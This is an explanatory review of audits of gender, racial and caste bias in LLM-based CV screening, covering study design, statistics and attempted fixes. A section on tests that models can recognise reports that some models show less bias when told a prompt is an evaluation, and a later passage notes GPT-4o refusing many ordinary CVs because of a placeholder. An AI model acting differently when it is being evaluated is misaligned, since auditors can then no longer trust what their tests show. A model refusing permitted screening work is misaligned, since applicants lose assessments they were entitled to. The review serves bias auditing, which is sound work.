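An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. The CVs were for 20 entry-level jobs in five US states. The researchers randomly assigned names, work history, education and skills, so the groups were equally qualified on average.

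| Applicants | Score compared with white men | Chance of scoring at least 80 compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.38 points higher | 1.7 percentage points higher |
| White women | 0.22 points higher | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Black men | 0.30 points lower | 1.4 percentage points lower |

The score differences look tiny on a 100-point scale, but many applicants were close to the cut-off. About 35% of all applicants scored 80 or more.

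Comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants is misleading, because Black women's higher scores nearly cancelled out Black men's lower ones, leaving an average difference of only 0.07 points.

The pattern held in jobs with a high share of women and in jobs with a low share. Women's advantage was larger for applicants in California and New York, and Black men's disadvantage was larger in Florida, Georgia and Texas. An and colleagues say the model may associate a state with its politics, but they call the evidence only suggestive because it comes from five states.

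For the 2025 version in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men, according to the researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). At a given cut-off score, the biases changed an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

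When Kline and colleagues sent applications to large US companies, human recruiters penalised Black names more on women's applications than on men's. The language models audited by An and colleagues instead penalised Black names on men's applications.

### Choosing between a man and a woman

The preference for women is larger when a model has to choose between two people. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026; first released in 2025) tested 22 models on pairs of CVs for 70 occupations. One CV in each pair had a man's name and the other a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped, so any difference in quality between the two CVs cancelled out.

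The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, and all 22 models significantly favoured women. Adding the applicant's sex to the CV increased the preference. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced which sex received which label, the preference disappeared.

When the models instead rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's advantage was negligible. Bai and colleagues also found a larger bias when GPT-4 compared people, though in their tests the bias followed stereotypes about women's work. *Fragile preferences* found a similar bias towards women in GPT-4o-mini, which chose them 54.8% of the time, but the order of the candidates had a much larger effect.

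In January 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, published a wider test, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026). Rozado asked 20 models to make 12 kinds of favourable decision, such as whom to promote or admit to a university, and 12 unfavourable ones, such as whom to lay off or evict. The models chose women for 54.1% of the favourable outcomes when names were the only signal of sex, and for 56.4% when the prompt also stated each person's sex.

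The models chose men for the unfavourable outcomes 51.3% of the time, close to an even split. In the favourable decisions, Rozado also found a very small difference between ethnic groups when the prompt stated ethnicity, but none when only names indicated it.

### Fourteen models compared

The largest comparison of models so far is the 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues, which used matched CVs for entry-level US jobs. In the table, a positive number means the model favoured white or male names, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female names. The label "n.s." marks gaps that were not statistically significant.

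| Model | Year | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
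| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | −0.40 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic announced it in 2025.

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and seven still did after a correction for the number of tests. Ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women, and nine still did after the correction.

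Most of the gaps are under one percentage point, but two are large enough to affect many applicants. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, almost as much as the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment had favoured white ones. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. It advanced only about a quarter of applicants, roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, so the men's impact ratio is about 0.79, which narrowly fails the four-fifths rule.

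The smallest gaps are harder to interpret. GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" to 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although the adverts and instructions were the same. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. If a model's overall rate of "yes" answers can change that much between two runs, a gap of half a point may not be a stable feature of the model.

### Did newer models reverse the bias?

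From their results, Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced a preference for white applicants from their training text, that post-training then pushed later models towards favouring minority applicants, and that better methods are now making models neutral.

The first part of this account depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023 in the audit. Other researchers tested versions of GPT-3.5 and got different results:

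| Audit | GPT-3.5's task | Result for sex | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured minority applicants |
| An and colleagues | Score entry-level CVs from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Favoured Black women and penalised Black men, compared with white men |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Decide whether to hire, in 24 fields | Favoured women | Not tested |
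| Gao and colleagues | Decide whether to offer a phone interview | Favoured men | Favoured white applicants |

Three of the four audits found that GPT-3.5 already favoured women. Gaebler and colleagues found the same tendency in other early models, including Claude 2, released in 2023. This is strong evidence against a general switch from favouring men to favouring women after 2023.

OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 over time, which could explain some of the disagreement. Gaebler and colleagues and Gerszberg and colleagues both used a version from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. But version changes can't explain all of the disagreement, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive race and gender bias and the other none.

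The task may also have affected the result. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected very few applicants. An employer with hundreds of applications would ask for a much shorter list, and a model might favour different groups when choosing among the strongest applicants.

The evidence about later models is firmer. All 13 leaned towards Black names, though some of the gaps were not statistically significant. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of this would be about 1 in 8,000. But the models were all tested on the same names and adverts, so a quirk in those materials could have affected every result.

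The audit tested the models only with a single prompt, entry-level jobs and one-word answers. Gao and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, the text it normally generates to work through a problem before it answers. The model's neutral result may not apply to an employer who leaves reasoning on.

Language models show little sign of a general move towards neutrality. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The idea of such a move comes mainly from three OpenAI models, whose racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names to 0.61 in favour of Black names and then to almost nothing.

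Post-training is a plausible cause of the later preferences. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably than an earlier model trained without human feedback, but only when the prompt named the group. An and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected. But nobody in these audits compared the same model before and after post-training, which would test this explanation directly.

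Gao and colleagues argue that models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, as would happen if one kind of training caused both preferences. In their figures, the correlation is about 0.31 across the 13 models with results for both race and gender. Without GPT-3.5-turbo, it falls to about −0.07, so the later models show no sign of a common cause.

### When race and sex combine

The audit by Gao and colleagues reports one racial gap for both sexes together, so it can't show whether newer models still penalise Black men. A preference for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men, as it nearly did in GPT-3.5's scores. This is a serious possibility, because most of the models that An and colleagues tested, including at least some released in 2024, penalised Black men.

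*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared versions of a CV representing six combinations of race and sex with the same CV without a name. The differences varied by model and type of job. In one test for a human resources job, a version of Gemini penalised only Black men. This exploratory result was statistically significant only before correction for the number of tests.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* provides the most detailed evidence on combinations of ethnicity and gender. The researchers wrote 100 CVs for real jobs in Singapore and removed all names. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. For example, volunteering at a mosque suggested a Malay applicant, and building computers suggested a man.

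Eighteen models assessed the CVs in two ways. In direct comparisons, each model chose between the original CV and a version with added details. In the scoring test, each model rated every CV from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job.

Chinese men ranked first most often in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring test. The average gap between the most and least successful groups was between 6 and 7 percentage points when the models did not explain their decisions.

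Sex mattered less than ethnicity, but here it often counted against women. In the scoring test, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. In the direct comparisons, men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian applicants but below them among Malay and Indian applicants.

These results are compatible with the preference for women's names. A hobby carries more information than a first name, so a lower score for an applicant who bakes may reflect how the model rates baking as well as how it rates women. The researchers found similar rankings in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, so relevance to the job probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

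They also ran a smaller test in which the CVs differed only in the languages the applicant spoke. The version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested, although none of the adverts required a particular language. An employer in Singapore might still find Mandarin useful, so even this test doesn't completely separate ethnicity from skill.

*Bias in the Tails* tested combined groups by changing only the applicant's name. It examined nearly a million CV summaries written by four models: GPT-4o-mini and smaller versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing how well the applicant suited the job.

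The summaries had almost the same average length and tone for every group, and their factual content was largely stable. The assessments varied more, especially in a few extreme cases, but did not consistently help or harm any one group. When another LLM made hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences made its decisions less stable. An applicant could therefore lose an interview because of her name even though the model treats her group no worse on average.

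### American and Indian names in late 2026

The newest of these audits, by Roy and colleagues in November 2026, tested four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The CVs covered 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon.

For the caste test, the researchers compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with other Indian surnames. They made 80 versions of each CV, half with men's first names and half with women's. The type of surname had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting.

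Individual scores could still differ sharply. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, GPT-OSS-120B scored "Pooja Nadar", who has a protected-caste surname, at 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78. For a legal job, Nemotron scored the applicant with the protected-caste surname at 78 and the other applicant at 55. The researchers chose these cases after seeing the results, so they are better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias.

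Earlier Indian studies had mixed results. According to Roy and colleagues, Zaveri and Shah (2025) found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while Rao and colleagues (2025) found that names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

Roy and colleagues also tested 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people, and compared ten combinations of ethnicity and sex. Three of the models showed no significant differences. Nemotron showed 29. For example, it gave an orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The researchers warn that the lack of significant differences in the other models doesn't prove they are neutral.

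The same four models reproduced strong stereotypes when the researchers asked them to invent names for people in different jobs. Fewer than 1% of the orthopaedic surgeons had women's names, compared with more than 90% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists. Protected-caste surnames made up 8% to 11% of the names on average, although protected castes are about 29% of India's population. This is clear representational harm, but the researchers found little sign in the scoring tests that it led to allocative harm.

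None of the audits described here covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. Gao and colleagues tested mostly smaller, cheaper versions, and Roy and colleagues tested only open-weight models. Employers therefore have little public evidence about how the most capable models treat applicants' names.

### Age, disability and other traits

Researchers have focused on race and sex partly because names signal them easily. None of these audits varied disability, and Gao and colleagues held age constant. Guilbeault and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored older men highest, but this is only indirect evidence because ChatGPT had written the CVs itself.

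Results for race and sex may not predict how a model treats other traits. The audit of GPT-3.5 that found no race or gender bias did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation, according to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice*. A model could therefore treat male and female names equally and still disadvantage women by penalising applicants who mention maternity leave.

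*Small Changes, Big Impact* cites Iso and colleagues (2025), who found that explicit race and gender bias was lower in newer models when they matched CVs to jobs, but that bias based on educational background was still significant.

The evidence on non-binary applicants is also thin. Gerszberg and colleagues gave some applicants the pronouns "they/them" and found that models generally rated them as more qualified than men or women. These applicants' chances of being hired followed no consistent pattern, and some models recommended paying them less than men while others recommended more. The researchers suspect that some models may not have interpreted the pronouns on a CV correctly.

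## Why do audits of the same kind of model disagree?

Audits of LLMs can disagree because researchers ask the models different questions. One researcher has a model score a single CV, another makes it choose between two, and another also allows a tie. Each of these designs can create or hide a gap between groups.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that changing the question could reverse the direction of a bias. That study was about charity, so *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) repeated the test with job applications. It found no reversal, and the order of the candidates mattered about as much as their race or sex.

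### Rating one application or ranking several

Lukk produced 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and used names to signal each claimant's race and sex. Fourteen models rated individual requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests side by side, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

In the ratings, the models gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. In the rankings, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind white ones and showed no significant difference for Black or Hispanic claimants. A researcher would therefore have reported a preference for minorities using only the ratings, but a penalty for Asian claimants using only the rankings. Both effects are small. A gap of 0.067 positions amounts to losing one place in about every 15 rankings.

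Lukk argues that such design choices explain why earlier audits disagree. Gaebler et al. and *The Silicon Ceiling* both had GPT-3.5 rate applicants one at a time but reached opposite conclusions, so the choice between rating and ranking can't be the whole explanation.

Rozado found that models clearly preferred women when choosing between two CVs, but that the preference was negligible when they scored each CV alone. Scoring CVs one at a time doesn't always remove the preference, however. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit set in Japan, reports that all five models tested scored women higher, though the difference was not significant in one.

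A yes-or-no question can also hide differences that a score would reveal. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score given by the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. Adding three preferred qualifications to the original raised the score to 81.2. Yet when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. A yes-or-no audit would probably miss a difference of a few points caused by a name, even though that difference could hurt the applicant's chances if the employer ranked people by score.

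### Testing the reversal in hiring

Vohra and Ravikiran started with 12 fictitious applications in each of three fields: hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need care first). They put each of the 40 names from Lukk's study on every application. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. The study took 40,726 requests.

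Before collecting any data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. None of the 36 differences was significant after a correction for the number of tests. These were the results for Black applicants in hiring, where a positive number means an advantage over white applicants:

| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
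|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking of four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The advantage in the ratings is in the same direction as Lukk's and about half the size. It may well be real, since four of the five models showed it and Black loan applicants had a similar advantage. It may also depend on the models' settings. When the researchers let two models reason before answering, the advantage fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

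Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's charity requests through their own five models. The effects were in the same directions as Lukk's, but the results were too imprecise to confirm either effect. The researchers conjecture that something about the charity requests produces the reversal.

### When "no difference" means something

An audit that finds no significant difference may have tested a fair model, or it may have been too small to detect the bias. One way to find out is to plant a disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them:

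| Gap planted | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected gaps of 0.25 or more but could not distinguish the two smallest gaps from zero. The effects in dispute are about as small as those two.

An equivalence test is more useful for small effects than an ordinary test, which starts by assuming that there is no gap. The equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the data can then rule that out. The researchers set the margin for rankings at 0.067 positions, the size of the penalty Lukk had found for Asian claimants.

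Their original hiring rankings were too imprecise for this test, so they collected five times as many. The difference between Black and white applicants was now 0.008 positions, with a standard error of about 0.0265. The distance from the margin, in standard errors, is:

(0.067 − 0.008) / 0.0265 ≈ 2.2

If the true gap were 0.067, an estimate this low would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that any gap in the hiring rankings is probably no larger than 0.052 positions. They decided to collect the extra rankings after seeing the first result, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker than a test planned from the start. However, they disclosed this and had fixed the margin beforehand.

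In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found. The planned comparisons did not separate Black men from Black women, so they could have missed the penalty for Black men that An and colleagues found. The researchers also did not check how strongly each model associated the names with race, and a model that did not make that association would look fair.

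### The order of candidates

In the rankings, applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions. This effect was nearly twice the largest difference between demographic groups (0.094 versus 0.049 standard deviations), but the estimates are too uncertain to establish which is larger.

Order had a much stronger effect when models had to choose between two CVs. Rozado found that models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time. If the woman's CV had always come first, a model with this bias but no preference between the sexes would have appeared to favour women by 27 percentage points. Rozado avoided this by swapping the names.

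Models sometimes favour the candidate they see second. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that three older models tended to choose the first of two strong CVs but the second of two weak ones. Roy and colleagues tested four newer models on pairs of CVs in which one was clearly stronger. All four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time.

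Swapping the order of the CVs prevents a false gap between groups, but it can also hide a real preference. If a model always picks the first CV, men and women each win half the time over both orders, even if the model would otherwise prefer one group. Yin and colleagues suggest raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, and asking the same question many times. In one case, this revealed that a model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one CV as the other, a preference that the order effect had completely hidden at a temperature of zero.

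Randomising the order doesn't help the applicant who happens to be in the wrong place. It only makes the disadvantage a matter of luck.

### Allowing or forbidding ties

Vohra and Ravikiran let the models rate applications as tied. The models did so every time the four applications were identical except for names signalling race. They also tied the applications in every group that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Ties are a sensible response to identical qualifications, but they leave the audit no differences to measure.

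Forbidding ties either reveals a model's preference or creates an arbitrary one. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of equally qualified men and women. It ties 90 pairs, chooses the woman in eight and the man in two, a gap of six points. If the researcher forbids ties and the model splits the 90 tied pairs in the same proportion, it will choose 80 women and 20 men, a gap of 60 points. The 60-point gap matters to an employer with one place to fill, and the six-point gap to an employer who can interview everyone who ties.

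The study therefore tests Lukk's reversal only when ties are possible, and a forced ranking might still produce it. However, allowing ties doesn't remove every gap. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, which used CVs that varied in languages and activities, allowed ties in both of its tests and still found differences between ethnic groups.

### Tests that models can recognise

A test is obvious when it uses four applications that are identical except for names that signal four different races. In a disguised test, the applications also differ in content, and researchers rotate the names so that, over many tasks, each racial group appears equally often with each application.

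Lukk found that when the requests for money were identical, the typical model gave every claimant the same amount every time. In the disguised tests that varied race, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of this increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random differences could not cancel out between models. They would raise the average in the disguised tests, but not where a model split the money equally.

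Vohra and Ravikiran measured the effect of chance in their rankings with placebo tests, which were disguised tests in which all the names signalled the same race and sex. They also asked the models, in a separate session, what earlier requests had been for. In their own words, the models described 89% of the obvious tests as tests of fairness or bias, compared with only 2% of the disguised tests and none of the single applications. But they also gave this answer for 89% of the tests that varied only a hobby or neighbourhood, so the clue may have been the repeated text rather than race.

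Results also depend on how researchers ask models whether they recognize a test. When given a multiple-choice question, the models labeled 70% of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but also 74% of the placebo tests, apparently because the list of options suggested the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *EvalDetectBench* that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could perform little better than chance on others.

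A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models showed a difference in compliance of more than 1%. But *Value Leakage* (2026) found in an experiment on donations that telling models the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced bias in almost all of them. Neither result concerns hiring, but the second is a good reason for audits to include disguised tests.

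### Wording

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied how prompts that resemble a bias test affect six open models. They described people by physical traits, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". Some prompts mentioned gender or gave an instruction, and others did neither. The researchers measured the change between two prompts as:

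shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

Suppose one prompt gives probabilities of 60% for "he", 20% for "she" and 20% for "they", and another gives 30%, 20% and 50%. The shift is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × (0.30 + 0 + 0.30), or 0.30. For most of the models, the average shift was about 0.5, so about half the probability moved to a different pronoun. Prompts that looked more like tests generally made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

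The choice of measure can exaggerate a small shift in a model's output. If the probability of "he" falls from 51% to 49% and that of "she" rises from 49% to 51%, a researcher who records only the more likely pronoun sees a complete reversal. When Gao and Kreiss changed the prompts in two published tests of gender bias to make gender more prominent, the scores shifted substantially and sometimes reversed. A model could have learned that discussions of gender bias tend to use more neutral language, and Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models detected the test.

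Ordinary rewording may matter less. Vohra and Ravikiran rephrased their hiring instructions without mentioning race or sex, and one version at first seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points compared with white applicants'. A mistake in assigning names caused this gap. Under the original instructions, the applications with Black names had averaged 2.96 and those with white names 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

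### The number of CVs

An audit can involve thousands of requests and still test very few sets of qualifications. The hiring part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study used 12 CVs, compared with 100 in *Small Changes, Big Impact* and about 24,000 matched pairs of profiles in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

More names or repeated requests can't make up for a shortage of CVs. Suppose a model's reaction to a Black name varies from one CV to another, with a standard deviation of 0.20 rating points. The uncertainty this adds to the average is:

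standard error = 0.20 / √(number of CVs)

With 12 CVs, the margin of error is about 0.11 points in either direction, more than twice the advantage Vohra and Ravikiran measured. With 6,000 CVs, it is about 0.005. Vohra and Ravikiran partly addressed the uncertainty from their small sample by leaving out each CV in turn, which never changed a main result by more than 0.02. This suggests that their results don't depend on any one of the 12 CVs, but other kinds of CV could still produce a different result.

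### Fair treatment by a poor judge

A program that chose applicants at random would pass every test that varies applicants' names, so researchers also need to measure validity, meaning whether a tool identifies qualified applicants.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of CVs for which they knew the right answer. They took a CV that met all of a job's requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. A valid screener should choose the stronger CV, and should decline to choose when two candidates are equally qualified and differ only in signals of race or sex.

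| Model | Chose the stronger CV, one qualification apart | Chose the stronger CV, three apart | Declined to choose between equals (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The ranges cover two sets of CVs, one written by Claude and one by Gemini. Llama 3.3 70B nearly always treated equal candidates as equal, but when two candidates differed by one qualification, it identified the better one only about half the time. Most of its mistakes were refusals to choose. An audit that changed only the candidates' names could have given it an excellent result.

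A model can also be good at recognising qualifications and still favour a group. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, several chose white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

These scores probably overstate how well the models would do in practice, since accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points on real CVs from an online forum. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, but Roy and colleagues found similar weaknesses in November 2026. When they removed required qualifications from CVs and asked models to check for them, MiniMax-M3 detected the omission only 26% of the time, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

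Writing style can also affect validity. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that models that judged applicants better were not necessarily more consistent when the same CV was reworded. LLMs also tend to favour text they generated themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, studies this problem in recruitment, where many applicants now use LLMs to polish their CVs.

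### What a defensible audit should report

An auditor should test the tool the way the employer uses it, and report the model version, full prompt, reasoning setting and any cut-off score. If the employer uses the tool to rank candidates, testing how it rates them one at a time isn't enough. Also testing other formats shows whether the result depends on how the question is asked. Gao and Kreiss also recommend varying the prompts and publishing the range of results, which would stop an auditor from reporting only the most convenient result.

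An audit report should state how many different CVs and names the auditor used, and confirm that every group received equally strong applications. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend repeating this check for each smaller part of an audit, where their own mistake occurred. If the model compared candidates, the report should also state whether the auditor allowed ties, how often they occurred, and how much the order of candidates affected the results. It should list results from obvious and disguised tests separately, since combining them could hide a gap.

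An auditor who finds no bias should report the interval around the estimate, the smallest gap the test could detect, and the result of a planted control. A separate test should measure how often the tool identifies the better-qualified candidate for the job.

The auditor also has to justify the margin below which a gap counts as negligible. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margin from Lukk's charity study. It was appropriate for testing Lukk's result, but it doesn't establish how large a gap is acceptable in hiring. Their yes-or-no test did not rule out a gap of half a percentage point between Black and white applicants, which would mean 50 fewer people on the shortlist for every 10,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group.

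## Can technical fixes remove the bias?

Technical fixes can shrink a particular gap between groups, sometimes almost to zero, but none tested so far removes bias in general. Deleting names leaves other clues to an applicant's sex and ethnicity. Telling a model to be fair often works in simple tests but fails in realistic ones. Editing a model's internal numbers has worked better, but few employers have access to them. Even a fix that works has to target one definition of fairness, which usually makes the results less fair by another.

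### Removing names and other signals

The simplest fix is to remove the applicant's name before the model reads the CV. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the audit set in Japan, tested this with 60 CVs, 12 pairs of male and female first names, and five models. With names visible, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. The researchers then used a program to replace every name with a placeholder, and women's advantage almost disappeared.

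Removing the names was bound to close the gap, because the name was the only difference between the two versions of each CV. Without it, the models received the same text twice, though they still gave different scores 17% of the time. The result is good evidence that names caused the gap, but it doesn't show what would happen with real CVs, which differ in more than the name.

The placeholder also caused GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42% of the CVs that contained it, apparently because of a safety filter. An employer who didn't check for refusals could lose those applicants.

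*Small Changes, Big Impact* measured how well Gemini 3 Flash could guess applicants' ethnicity and sex from CVs without names. The researchers varied which personal details the CVs included. The results are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Details left in the CV | Ethnicity | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
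| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An applicant's languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, while sex became easier to infer as details were added. Human volunteers who saw all the details did about as well as the model, so hiding names from recruiters doesn't reliably hide ethnicity or sex either. The researchers had chosen stereotypical details, and these traits may be harder to infer from real CVs.

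An employer could delete these details too, but some languages are useful at work, and even ordinary verbs can be proxies for sex.

Deleting the name may also come too late if an LLM has already used it to write the CV. When ChatGPT invented CVs, for example, it gave women more recent graduation dates than men, and those dates would remain after the name was deleted. Leininger and Veit (2026) designed an audit for such traces in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*. They take anonymous profiles from a German job-matching platform, add names that suggest a sex and ethnicity, and have LLMs write the CVs. They then remove the names and test whether the CVs still reveal the suggested sex or ethnicity.

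### Changing the training data or labels

An employer that trains its own model can correct the records first. Adding more women's CVs helps little if the labels are wrong, so the employer may need to change the labels.

In the earlier worked example, an employer hired 10% of 8,000 men and 6% of 2,000 women. To equalise the rates, someone would have to relabel 80 rejected women as hired. If 16 of them were among the 400 women who used the word "women's", the word's weight would fall to zero. Choosing the 80 is hard because hiring records seldom show which rejections were unfair, and relabelling the wrong women would train the model to score weaker CVs higher.

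Equalising the rates can also make a model look fairer than it is. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues with data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring. After they equalised success rates across groups in the data, their models appeared unbiased on the usual measures. But the labels used to test the models were biased too, and when the researchers corrected those labels, a gap of 10 percentage points remained.

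Another approach leaves the labels alone and hides the applicant's group from the model. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested this with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on invented profiles whose target scores were biased by gender. Both models learned the bias from the text. Either of two methods for reducing the gender information available to the models stopped them from reproducing the bias, even though the target scores were still biased.

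*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) explains mathematically why a model that predicts biased labels perfectly is more likely to inherit their bias if its input indicates which group a person belongs to. The paper therefore proposes replacing the long list of numbers that a language model makes from an application with features from a readable rubric. A rubric might record years of relevant experience and ignore the applicant's choice of verbs. The paper also shows that a model can treat nearly identical applicants differently even if its labels are unbiased, so correcting the labels isn't always enough.

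### Instructing the model to be fair

An employer that uses a commercial LLM usually can't change its training, but it can change the prompt. Gerszberg and colleagues tried two ways of changing the prompt. The models they tested tended to favour women in hiring but not in pay. With the basic prompt, the models also generally rated women as more qualified than men with the same CV.

The researchers tested two remedies, first separately and then together. In one, they asked the model to give reasons for its answer. In the other, they told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly.

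Neither remedy worked consistently, and the diversity statement often made the hiring gap clearer. With ordinary male and female names, the gap was statistically significant in two of six models under the basic prompt and in five of six with the statement. One version of Llama 2 became up to three times as likely to hire women as men under one of the modified prompts. The remedies worked better on pay but didn't remove that gap either. The largest pay gap, Mistral's in consulting, occurred when the prompt included the diversity statement.

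Asking the models for reasons also reduced candidates' chance of being hired by 15% to 40%, depending on the names and the rest of the prompt. An employer that added this request to make hiring fairer would also make it harder for every candidate to be hired.

The study's overall measure of bias is a poor guide to how much either remedy helped. For each pair of groups, the measure is 1 minus the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A gap with a p-value of 0.01 therefore scores 0.99, and one with a p-value of one in a billion scores almost exactly 1, even though the second gap could be many times larger.

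Asking models to explain their decisions didn't help in *Small Changes, Big Impact* either. The average gap between the most and least successful groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons, and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring test. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant pattern.

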